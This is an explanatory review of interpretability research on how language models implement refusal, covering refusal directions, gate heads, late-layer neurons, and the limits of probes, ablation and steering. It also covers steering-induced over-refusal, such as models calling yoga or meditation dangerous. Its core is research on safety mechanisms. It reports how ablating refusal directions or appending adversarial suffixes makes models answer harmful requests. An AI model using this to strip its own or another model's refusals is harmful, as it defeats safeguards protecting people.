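# How different language models implement refusal, and why to find out before intervening

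## How a model comes to refuse, and what it means to ask for the mechanism

Refusal is the behaviour in which a large language model declines a user's request. Developers train it into nearly every chat model, mainly to keep the model from helping with things like weapons, fraud and malware. The usual way to measure it is to send a model harmful requests and count how many it declines. This count doesn't reveal the model's refusal mechanism, which is the internal computation that leads from the request to the refusal. Researchers have reported different mechanisms in different models, and some argue that anyone who wants to change how a model refuses should first find out which mechanism it has.

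### One request, from text to first word

Suppose a user types, "Write a letter that tricks a pensioner into giving me her bank password." Software first wraps the request in a chat template, a fixed set of special markers showing where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. It then cuts the whole string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position.

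The model, a transformer, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of layer $l$ at position $i$ as two additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention term is the combined output of many attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one. These heads give the template's last marker a summary of the request, although the marker itself contains none of it. The MLP term is the output of the feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons adds its own fixed vector in proportion to how strongly it responds. Both terms add to the stream and leave its earlier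 contents in place, so a researcher can ask what each head or neuron contributed, though there are many of them. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, counts 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, and Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, count 350,208 feed-forward neurons in the smaller Qwen3-4B.

The equation leaves out normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a component processes it. In most designs this is a minor detail, but Google's Gemma models also rescale a component's output before adding it to the residual stream. A neuron with a large output therefore may not make a large contribution, and Liu and colleagues had to correct their measurements for this.

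After the last layer, an output matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and runs again to produce the next one. The reply to the letter request will probably be a refusal if it opens with "Sorry" and a letter if it opens with "Sure".

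Liu and colleagues turn this into a single number, the refusal logit gap. They take a small set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that open refusals and a small set $\mathcal{A}$ that open compliant replies, and subtract one average score from the other:

$$F = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} z_t \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{A}} z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ at the first position of the reply. With invented scores of 14 for "I" and 12 for "Sorry", against 9 for "Sure" and 7 for "Here", the gap is 13 − 8 = 5, and a positive gap predicts refusal. The sign matched the reply that the model went on to write for 94–100% of harmful prompts in three model families: Qwen, Meta's Llama and Gemma.

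The gap takes little compute to measure, and much of the work on late layers depends on it, but it measures how a reply opens, not whether the reply helps anyone. Results also depend on which words are on the lists. When Liu and colleagues swapped in an entirely different refusing token, only 30% of the neurons they had singled out were selected again. The wording of refusals also changes over time. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while by early 2026 the rate was 0–4%. A list built around "Sorry" would miss most refusals from such newer models.

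### How training produces refusals

Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, produces a base model with no firm habit of refusing. The model acquires that habit in post-training, for which developers combine three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, some of which contain refusals. In preference training, developers give it pairs of replies to the same request and shift probability towards the reply that raters preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The combination of methods varies between models. Arditi and colleagues class the early Qwen and Yi chat models as products of fine-tuning, and Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 as products of preference training.

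All three methods evaluate only the model's output and don't specify which heads or neurons should produce it, so training can result in any internal arrangement that gives the right replies.

The mechanism that training produces is easiest to observe in OLMo-3, because its developer, Ai2, publishes checkpoints from before, during and after post-training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extracted the direction that separates refused from answered requests in the finished model and compared it with its nearest counterpart in the base model. The cosine between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.155, about twice the matched random baseline. So the base model had a faint precursor of the refusal direction, but most of that direction was new. The directions that encode moral content, by contrast, were almost fully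 formed by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees.

Liu and colleagues compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training and found that every change above their threshold was in the attention weights. None of the 50 feed-forward neurons they had identified was among the changed parameters, yet the refusal logit gap had risen from about +4 to about +16. They interpret this as training having rerouted signals through existing neurons. Although this looks like the opposite of the previous result, the two may well be compatible, because existing neurons can produce a new direction if attention drives them in a new combination. However, the results come from different models, and nobody has run both measurements on the same one.

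### Recognising, deciding, writing

Refusal involves three stages of computation that can occur separately: recognising harm (the activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests), deciding to refuse (the activations determine which kind of reply will follow) and writing the refusal (the scores of particular words rise until "I" or "cannot" is selected). Saying that a model refuses because it "sees" that a request is harmful conflates these stages. Their names don't imply that the model deliberates.

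*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recognising harm from deciding to refuse in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. It examines cases where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these cases mostly grouped by harmfulness, whatever the model went on to do. At the last token of the chat template, they grouped by whether the model refused.

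A grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answers no, but its answer tended to change to yes when they added the harmfulness direction to its activations. When they added the refusal direction instead, the answer stayed no, even though adding that direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests. These different effects suggest that harmfulness and refusal are not the same internal quantity.

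Other studies also find a split between recognizing harm and refusing. In a small experiment on medical requests, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found signs of safety concern while the model was reading, both in the 14 harmful requests it refused and in the 6 it answered. Explicit refusal language was readable in only 5 of the 14 refused cases at that stage, but in all 14 once the model was generating. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with access to software tools retain substantial information about harmfulness but translate it into refusal differently. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

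People most often overlook the writing stage. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows this stage for ten harmful requests by decoding the residual stream at each layer as though that layer were the last, and marking where "sorry" or "cannot" becomes the top prediction. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced all three stages in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and the major Indian languages. Refused and answered prompts differed most along the harm direction at layer 9. The effect of steering fell sharply past layers 11 and 12, which they take as the point where the model commits to its decision. The change that accompanies an actual refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer and was largest at the end of the network.

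When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction to Sarvam-30B once, at layer 10, the scores of refusing words rose for about two layers, but the effect was gone by the output. When they added it at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. So in this model, the refusal builds up over the course of the reply, and a measurement at the first token captures only its beginning. But Sarvam-30B writes out a reasoning trace before it answers, and they did not test whether the same holds for another model that does this.

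Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studies political censorship in nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and proposes a similar division into detecting, routing and generating. Frank uses "routing" to mean the learned process that maps a detected concept to a policy, such as refusing, answering plainly, evading or reciting propaganda.

### Three candidate mechanisms

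"Architecture" has two senses in this literature. One is the design of the network: how many layers and heads it has, where it normalises, and whether every token passes through the same feed-forward layer or through a few of many "experts". The other is the way a model's safety behaviour is organised within that design. Models with similar designs can have different refusal mechanisms. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are both conventional transformers of about the same size, yet in Reblitz-Richardson's tests, refusal in OLMo-3 depended on a narrow signal of harm, while refusal in Llama depended on much broader moral content.

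There are three main proposals for what the mechanism is.

In the separable-direction mechanism, refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream. The model refuses when its activations point far enough along that direction and answers otherwise. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

In an attention gate, one head in the middle of the network, the gate head, reads the detected content and triggers later amplifier heads, which strengthen a signal towards refusal. Frank used circuit analysis to locate such gates in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, at a different place in each.

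In late-layer suppression, feed-forward neurons near the end of the network raise the scores of refusing words and lower those of complying ones. Liu and colleagues identified 50 such neurons in the last seven of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. Of these, 22 promote refusal and 28 suppress compliance.

A toy case shows how models that refuse the same requests can differ so much inside. In it, two circuits each choose between two replies, "refuse" and "comply", by picking the one with the higher score.

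| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | refuse 0, comply 2 (gap −2) | refuse 6, comply 2 (gap +4) |
| Circuit B | refuse 0, comply 2 (gap −2) | refuse 0, comply −4 (gap +4) |

When circuit A detects harm, it adds 6 to the refusing score. Circuit B instead subtracts 6 from the complying score. With two options, softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so both circuits give the same probabilities. No test of their replies could tell them apart, and neither could training, which uses only the replies. An engineer who wants firmer refusals could tell them apart by doubling whatever raises the refusing score. On harmful requests, this increases the refusing score's lead over the complying score from 4 to 10 in A but changes nothing in B, which has no part that raises the refusing score.

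### The thesis, and who needs it

The engineer's predicament illustrates the argument for finding out how a model refuses before intervening. Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim for it, writing that a ratio computed from the model's last layer "predicts the appropriate intervention mode". Kompella and Mahajan ask only that people measure the available levers in each model before they edit it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

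1. Models that refuse the same requests can do so through different internal computations.
2. Tests on a model's activations can show which computation it uses, and they cost less than simply trying every intervention.
3. An intervention acts on particular parts of a model, so its benefits and side effects depend on whether refusal runs through those parts.
4. The mechanism that the tests find is also at work in the requests for which someone wants to change the model's behaviour.
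5. Therefore anyone who wants to change how a model refuses should find the mechanism first and choose the intervention afterwards.

The toy circuits show only that premise 1 is possible. The other premises are also empirical, and the conclusion depends on all of them. For example, if we could try every intervention quickly and safely, premise 2 would be false, and diagnosis would be optional no matter how much models differ.

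Developers who want to strengthen refusals need to know which stage is failing. Sarvam-30B refuses harmful requests less reliably in Indian languages than in English. Kompella and Mahajan found that its harm directions in English and the Indian languages nearly coincide (cosine about 0.9), and they place the failure at a later stage. Teaching the model to recognise harm in Indian languages would therefore probably not fix the problem.

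Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, raises the same problem. Zhao and colleagues found that at the end of the instruction, the activations for these requests mostly cluster with those for other harmless requests. More training on what counts as harmful may therefore help little, because the model already recognizes most of them as harmless.

A count of refusals can mislead auditors of open-weight models. In one model family that Frank examined for political censorship, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations while the slant of the answers rose to the top of his scale. Examining a model's internals can reveal what such a count misses. But in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that findings about refusal mechanisms apply to the particular models tested and do not establish a model's overall safety.

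## What probes, ablations and activation swaps can show

The argument for finding the mechanism first depends on tests that can tell one mechanism from another. Researchers use six main tests on a model's activations, and these tests support conclusions of different strength. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such tests by the causal ladder, computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of evidence, and use refusal as their worked example.

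Causal claims about refusal come in three levels, from weakest to strongest. Association means that an activation varies with refusal. Intervention means that changing the activation changes refusal. A counterfactual concerns a single run, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that it answered. Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. For example, a classifier may be able to read refusal from layer 12 even if that layer doesn't compute it. Even an experiment in which changing layer 12 changes refusal doesn't show that layer 12 is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change will work on new kinds of prompts.

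| Test | What the researcher does | Rung | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fits a simple classifier to activations | Association | The activations contain information that predicts refusal |
| Direct logit attribution | Divides the refuse-or-answer score among components | Association | The component writes part of the score directly |
| Ablation | Removes a component's or a direction's contribution | Intervention | Refusal of the tested prompts depends on it |
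| Activation patching | Copies an activation from one run into another | Intervention | The activation carries something that affects refusal |
| Interchange test | Swaps one component's activation between two matched prompts | Intervention | The component carries something specific to the harmful prompt |
| Steering | Adds a chosen vector to the activations | Intervention | The vector can control refusal |

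Joshi and colleagues don't explicitly classify direct logit attribution, but by their criterion it belongs with association, because it only involves arithmetic on values from an ordinary run. None of the six tests reaches the counterfactual rung, which also requires a model of how the components affect one another.

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods used and found that about half had wording that can imply more than the method shows. A typical claim is that a model "encodes" a concept, when a probe has only predicted it. The figure is rough because a language model did most of the annotation and the result ranges from 47% to 54% depending on how one treats conventional phrases.

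### Why a perfect probe proves little

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the total. Frank computes the weights by ridge regression:

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Each row of $X$ holds the activation for one prompt, $y$ holds the labels, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large.

In his study of political censorship, Frank used probes to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls, and they did so perfectly in all nine models, at every layer he tested. The same kind of probe separated food from technology just as well, so perfect separation alone doesn't show that the models represent political sensitivity in some special way. When Frank shuffled the labels at random, the probe on Qwen3-8B still reached 100% accuracy from layer 3 onwards.

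An activation in Qwen3-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,096 weights and only 48 labels to fit. With so many more weights than examples, it can fit almost any labelling.

A more informative test uses material not used to train the probe. Frank trained probes on five of his six political topics and tested them on the sixth. Average accuracy at each model's best layer ranged from 91.7% to 100% across eight models, while probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance, about 50%, on unseen prompts. The accuracies for the real labels are somewhat inflated, because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results and some topics had only two test prompts. Over a band of layers he fixed in advance, the average was 78.8% for GLM-4 and 83.3% for Phi-4. Both are still well above chance, so the probes had picked up something general about political sensitivity.

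Even this doesn't show that the model uses the information to decide whether to refuse. GLM-4-9B's activations allowed 91.7% accuracy on unseen topics, but Frank notes in his later work on routing that the model never refuses political questions.

A probe may also just be detecting the wording of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) checks for this by comparing probes with classifiers that use only features of the text, such as its length and keywords. The models in this study refuse because they don't know a fact, not because a request is harmful. Questions about events after Qwen3-1.7B's training data ended usually name a year, so a text classifier could identify them with about 95% accuracy, and a probe with 98% accuracy added little. When the task was to predict whether the model would refuse or invent an answer, the probe beat the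 best text classifier by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was only 2.2 points, within the noise.

### Dividing up the final score

Direct logit attribution makes use of the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If every component adds its output to the stream, the refusal logit gap $F$ should divide into one part per component:

$$F \approx \sum_c a_c, \qquad a_c = \frac{u \cdot o_c}{s}$$

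Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ adds to the stream at the final position, $u$ is the average output-matrix vector of the refusing tokens minus that of the complying tokens, and $s$ is the factor by which the last normalisation rescales the stream in that run. The component's share of the gap is $a_c / F$, so a head that contributes 0.05 to a gap of 5 has a share of 1%.

The method needs only one run per prompt, so it can screen thousands of components with little compute. But it measures only what each component adds to the score directly. If a head in the middle of the network adds a small signal that causes twenty later heads to push the output toward refusal, the method attributes nearly all of the effect to those twenty heads.

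### Changing the activations

Ablation removes something and measures what happens to the behaviour. A researcher can set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, or remove just one direction from an activation $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is a vector of length 1 along that direction. If refusals become rarer, refusal of the tested prompts depended on what was missing. However, a network without one of its parts may be in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use, and the behaviour may change for that reason alone.

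Activation patching avoids some of this problem by substituting an activation that the model produces on another prompt. For example, a researcher can run the model on the request for a letter that tricks a pensioner and on a similar but harmless request for a letter thanking her. The researcher then repeats the harmful run with one head's activation copied from the harmless run. If the refusal logit gap falls, that head was carrying something that differs between the two requests. Copying the head's activation from the harmful run into the harmless one tests whether it can push the model towards refusal.

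The interchange test applies this pair of swaps to one component at a time, using closely matched prompts. Frank calls the first swap a test of necessity and the second a test of sufficiency. Features that the two prompts share don't affect the result, so the test is more specific than ablation. But it is less reliable if the harmful prompt is also longer or ruder, because the swapped activation carries those differences too.

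Frank's test shows "necessity" only in a weak sense. Joshi and colleagues reserve the word for the claim that a particular refusal would not have happened without the component, whereas Frank measures an average fall in the signal towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the fall was only 1.1% for the head that he identifies as the gate. The effect is statistically reliable, but it doesn't show that removing this one head would end refusal.

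The choice of test can change which component looks important. The same head ranked below 150th out of 1,152 by direct logit attribution, sixth by ablation and first by interchange.

Steering adds a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the model then refuses requests that it would normally answer, $v$ gives some control over refusal, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses $v$. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B. The directions differed geometrically, yet steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. If many directions work, success with one can't identify which one the model relies on. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also warns that successful steering by addition doesn't establish that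 a single direction reliably controls refusal.

The direction that best predicts refusal is not necessarily the most effective one for producing it. Kazei compared several candidate directions in Qwen3-1.7B, including one from a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary), and one from directly optimising the scores of words that open refusals. They lay 50–81 degrees apart, but a strong enough push along any of them made the model open its reply like a refusal. The probe's direction needed about twice as strong a push as the autoencoder feature. Another probe, fitted before the final normalisation, separated refusals from invented answers as well as any other candidate but had the weakest effect.

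Kazei's method partly accounts for this result, because he optimised one direction for the same opening words he then counted. But that doesn't explain why two probes that classified equally well had different effects. This difference means that classification accuracy is a poor guide to a direction's causal effect, at least for refusals that come from missing knowledge. Kazei did not test whether the direction coincides with the one for harmful requests.

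### When one component can stand in for another

Ablation can also miss a component that matters. In an invented example, a model refuses when its total refusal score is above 2, and components A and B each add 3 to the score on a harmful request. Ablating either one alone leaves a score of 3, so the model still refuses.

| | A writes | B writes | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3 | 3 | 6 | Refuses |
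| A removed | 0 | 3 | 3 | Refuses |
| B removed | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

A researcher who removes the two components one at a time and looks only at the replies will conclude that neither matters. Direct logit attribution assigns half of the total to each. Copying A's activation into a harmless request, where the total is normally 0, raises the total to 3 and causes a refusal. A is therefore sufficient for refusal, but it isn't necessary, because the model still refuses when A is removed.

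Recording the score as well as the reply helps, because the score falls from 6 to 3 when A is removed. But suppose that B normally adds nothing to the score and adds 3 only when A is inactive. Removing A then leaves the score at 3, and direct logit attribution on an ordinary run attributes nothing to B. Removing both is the only ablation that reveals B's role.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report behaviour of this kind in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders to search for sets of features on which refusal depends, and tested them on 861 harmful prompts. The search identified 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, but 77 and 1,656 of these, respectively, were inactive on the prompts for which the search had marked them as critical. Leaving these inactive features out of the ablation reduced the number of harmful prompts that the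 model answered from about 600 to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive feature should make no difference.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that the silent features switch on when ablation removes others, and their recordings support this. In Llama, 74% of the redundant features became active on the template's special tokens after the ablation, nearly always on the marker that opens the text. It is less clear that these features are a backup for recognising harm. Attention copies information only from earlier positions, so the opening marker can't receive information about the request, and activity there must come from the ablation itself. The features may still influence refusal, since later positions can read from that marker. When the researchers raised the features' values on harmless prompts, Gemma first called meditation potentially harmful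 and then refused to discuss it, whereas in Llama the word "no" merely appeared in some replies.

Their study also offers some evidence on whether the features that predict safety refusal also control it. When the Llama features with the largest weights in a linear probe were ablated, the model answered only 101 of the harmful prompts. With a method that accounts for interactions between features, it answered about 490, though this method had an advantage because it looked for features similar to those that had already proved important.

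Redundancy appears in the weights too. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) audited methods for selecting important neuron rows, which are rows of a weight matrix that each produce one number of a component's output. They used each method to pick rows that favour compliance on harmful prompts, set those rows to zero and checked whether the model refused more often.

Two of the methods trace a score back to the parts of the network that produced it. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards one layer at a time, while integrated gradients adds up the score's sensitivity along a path of inputs. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the rows that either method ranked highest raised refusal of prompts about hate and crime to at least 82%. But the two methods' top-ranked rows overlapped by only 3–6% in each of the four models tested. Removing any of many different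 sets of rows can therefore produce refusals, and none of these sets can be called the mechanism. Eswar and colleagues say they tested sufficiency, not necessity. The rows also promote compliance, so the audit doesn't locate the components that normally produce a refusal.

In experiments by Eswar and colleagues, integrated gradients won nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the best selection method depended on the type of harm. Eswar and colleagues describe the best method as reversing between Llama and Qwen, which simplifies these results. The change may have as much to do with size as with model family. Either way, a method that works on one model needs checking again on the next.

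A reproducible ranking still needs this check. Ranking rows by average activation gave nearly the same order from 8 text samples as from 128, but zeroing the rows it selected in Llama-3.1-8B *lowered* refusal of hateful prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%.

### Comparisons that make a result credible

Almost any large change to a network alters its replies, so researchers need to compare each intervention with a random one of the same size. Randomly chosen components should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because otherwise the method may have found only the right depth. As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal of prompts about crime was 93% with the selected rows and 26% on average with random ones. For medical prompts, it was 77% and 0.3%. The particular rows clearly mattered, although they ran this control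 for only one model and one selection method, with three random sets for each type of harm.

In steering experiments, the random control vector should be as long as the real one. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) amplified two groups of features in Gemma-2-9B while the model answered harmless questions. The model refused 8 of 50 questions with one group and 7 of 50 with the other, and in one case it described learning Spanish as potentially dangerous. Random features of matched size produced no refusals in 150 attempts, so even these low rates are meaningful.

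Random directions can also affect refusal. In Kazei's tests on Gemma 2 2B, the refusal direction turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, and random directions of the same length turned 3–20%. In Qwen3-1.7B, one random direction disrupted refusals once the added vector was larger than the activation itself. A single random vector is therefore a weak control. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that refuse questions about uninformative images, acknowledges that its controls establish specificity only against the few fixed directions it tried, and only under two of its seven instruction conditions.

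Researchers also need to test on prompts they didn't use to choose the layer, direction or strength. Frank first chose one ablation strength on prompts that overlapped with his test set, then repeated the experiment with separate sets and got the same result. A larger sample did change his results when he compared how 46 models answer political questions. Bias appeared widespread with 8 prompts per condition, but most of it disappeared with 32.

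An intervention that increases refusal needs testing on harmless prompts, including difficult ones. The edits by Eswar and colleagues for hate and crime looked precise on the matched harmless prompts, where the model refused at most 8%. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark for over-refusal, their edits raised refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22–34 percentage points. Without these additional tests, the model could have seemed safer when it had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

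### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

All the interventions require a way to score the outcome. The simplest is to search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared this method with an independent judge on 160 replies. Of the replies the method flagged, 98% were refusals, but it found only 57.5% of all refusals. It missed replies in which the model declined in other words, for example by objecting that a request perpetuates a stereotype.

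The counter did worst when steering was strongest, agreeing with the judge on only half the replies. Many of the replies at that strength were repetitive nonsense, which contains no refusal phrase. An ablation that breaks a model can therefore appear to have removed refusal without other damage.

Counting phrases can also overcount refusals, because a reply can open like a refusal and then answer. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B strongly along the probe's direction on questions it had answered wrongly, 97–100% of the replies opened with refusal vocabulary, but a judge classed only 30% as refusals. The rest went on to answer after words like "As of 2024". Forcing the opening words without changing the activations produced about the same share of refusals.

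This affects the refusal logit gap, which also measures only the first token. Its sign predicted the reply well in the models that Liu and colleagues tested, but a steered model may begin a refusal that it doesn't finish. Eswar and colleagues' evaluation also risks being circular, because they selected rows by their effect on words that open refusals, then scored the replies with a classifier that is sensitive to refusal wording. The edits also worked on a benchmark with 45 other categories of harm, which makes it unlikely that the model had learned only the wording, but Eswar and colleagues concede that a judge less dependent on set phrases would be the definitive check.

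Using a model to judge replies solves only part of the problem. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rated garbled replies as safe, so they switched to a classifier that looks for harmful content. In Frank's censorship study, AI judges labeled replies as politically evasive two to three times as often as human raters did. It is safer to read whole replies, count refusals, real answers and broken text separately, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

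## Refusal as a separable direction

The separable-direction account is the simplest of the three proposals. If it is right, moving a model's activations backward along one direction should stop refusals, and moving them forward should cause refusals, with little other effect. Most later work on the refusal mechanism either builds on this account or disputes it.

### How to compute the direction

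Researchers usually find the direction by taking a difference of means. They run the model on a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, record the activation $h(p)$ for each prompt at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B} h(p), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

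The vector $\hat r$ points the same way as $r$ but has length 1. Researchers then test the direction with two operations from the previous section: ablation, $h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$, and steering, in which they add the whole difference, $h + r$.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (5, 6) on harmful prompts and (2, 2) on harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the model refuses whenever $h\cdot\hat r$ is above 5.

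| | Activation | Position along $\hat r$ | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (5, 5) | 7 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, direction removed | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless request | (1, 3) | 3 | Answers |
| Harmless request, $r$ added | (4, 7) | 8 | Refuses |

Ablation changes only an activation's component along $\hat r$, so in principle it can remove refusal and nothing else. But it sets that component to 0 for every prompt, while harmless prompts average 2.8. So it doesn't move harmful requests to where the harmless ones are, and it shifts the harmless ones too. One has to measure whether this shift affects the model's ordinary answers.

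### The evidence from 13 models

Arditi and colleagues made the original case for a single refusal direction. They compared a model's average activations on 128 harmful prompts from several public collections with those on 128 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. This gave them a candidate direction for every layer and every template token after the user's request. Using another 32 prompts of each kind, they chose the candidate that reduced refusal the most when removed, provided it also caused refusal when added and barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts.

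The search for a refusal direction excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might only represent an opening word such as "I". Removing it would keep the model from writing that word without changing any earlier processing that determines whether it refuses. Among the remaining layers, the best direction was about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B but more than three-quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

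Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on the direction by removing it at every layer and token position while the models answered 100 harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these requests, but they refused fewer without the direction, and a safety classifier found harmful content in their replies. The researchers also tested whether the direction is enough to produce refusal by adding it at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

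The effect of adding the direction varies more between models than the headline result suggests. Arditi and colleagues added it on harmless validation prompts and measured the average log-odds that the reply would open with a refusing token. The average was 7.7 for Llama-3 8B, which is near certainty, but 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, which is only slightly above even odds.

Both tests edit the model's activations, but a smaller experiment on Qwen 1.8B changed only the prompt. Arditi and colleagues appended an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that gets the model to answer harmful requests. The suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless prompts, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the request, but here they attended to the suffix. The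 experiment covered only one suffix in one model, but it suggests that activation along the direction changes with the behaviour even when nobody edits the activations.

Calling refusal "separable" on this evidence combines three claims: one direction is enough to control refusal, that direction can be changed without damaging the model's other abilities, and refusal is distinct from recognizing harm. Any of these could be true of a model without the others.

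### Is one direction enough?

Even in the original study, removing the refusal direction worked much less well on Llama-2 models when they had their default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Arditi and colleagues tested some models with and without this prompt on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. After the removal of its refusal direction, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests with its system prompt and 75% without it. The figures were 23% and 80% for Llama-2 7B, and 4% and 63% for Llama-2 70B.

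Llama-2's system prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's is minimal. This wording doesn't seem to explain the gap, because giving Llama-2's prompt to the Qwen models made no significant difference. Across 12 varied system prompts, the rate averaged 30% for Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and 77% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Instructions can therefore restore much of Llama-2's refusal when the direction is missing, and they must do so through some other part of the activations. In Qwen, the single direction accounts for much more of the behaviour.

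Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found a sharper failure in Qwen3, a family of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. His method first fits a classifier $f$ that can draw curved boundaries between harmful and harmless activations. It then averages, over the $n$ prompts, how the classifier's output changes around each activation $x_i$:

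$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

The leading eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions along which the output changes fastest. A researcher can test as many of them as they want, whereas a difference of means gives only one direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful content.

| Model | Unmodified | One direction removed (difference of means) | Three removed (Winninger's method) | Five removed (Winninger's method) |
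|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 65% | 75% | 96% |

Winninger extracted single directions from Qwen3-8B in four ways, and none raised the rate above 23%, so the result doesn't seem to come from a poorly chosen direction. Removing up to ten random directions changed nothing in the 8B and 14B models. But in the 1.7B model, removing random directions raised the rate from 22% to 45%, so part of the apparent success there comes from general disruption.

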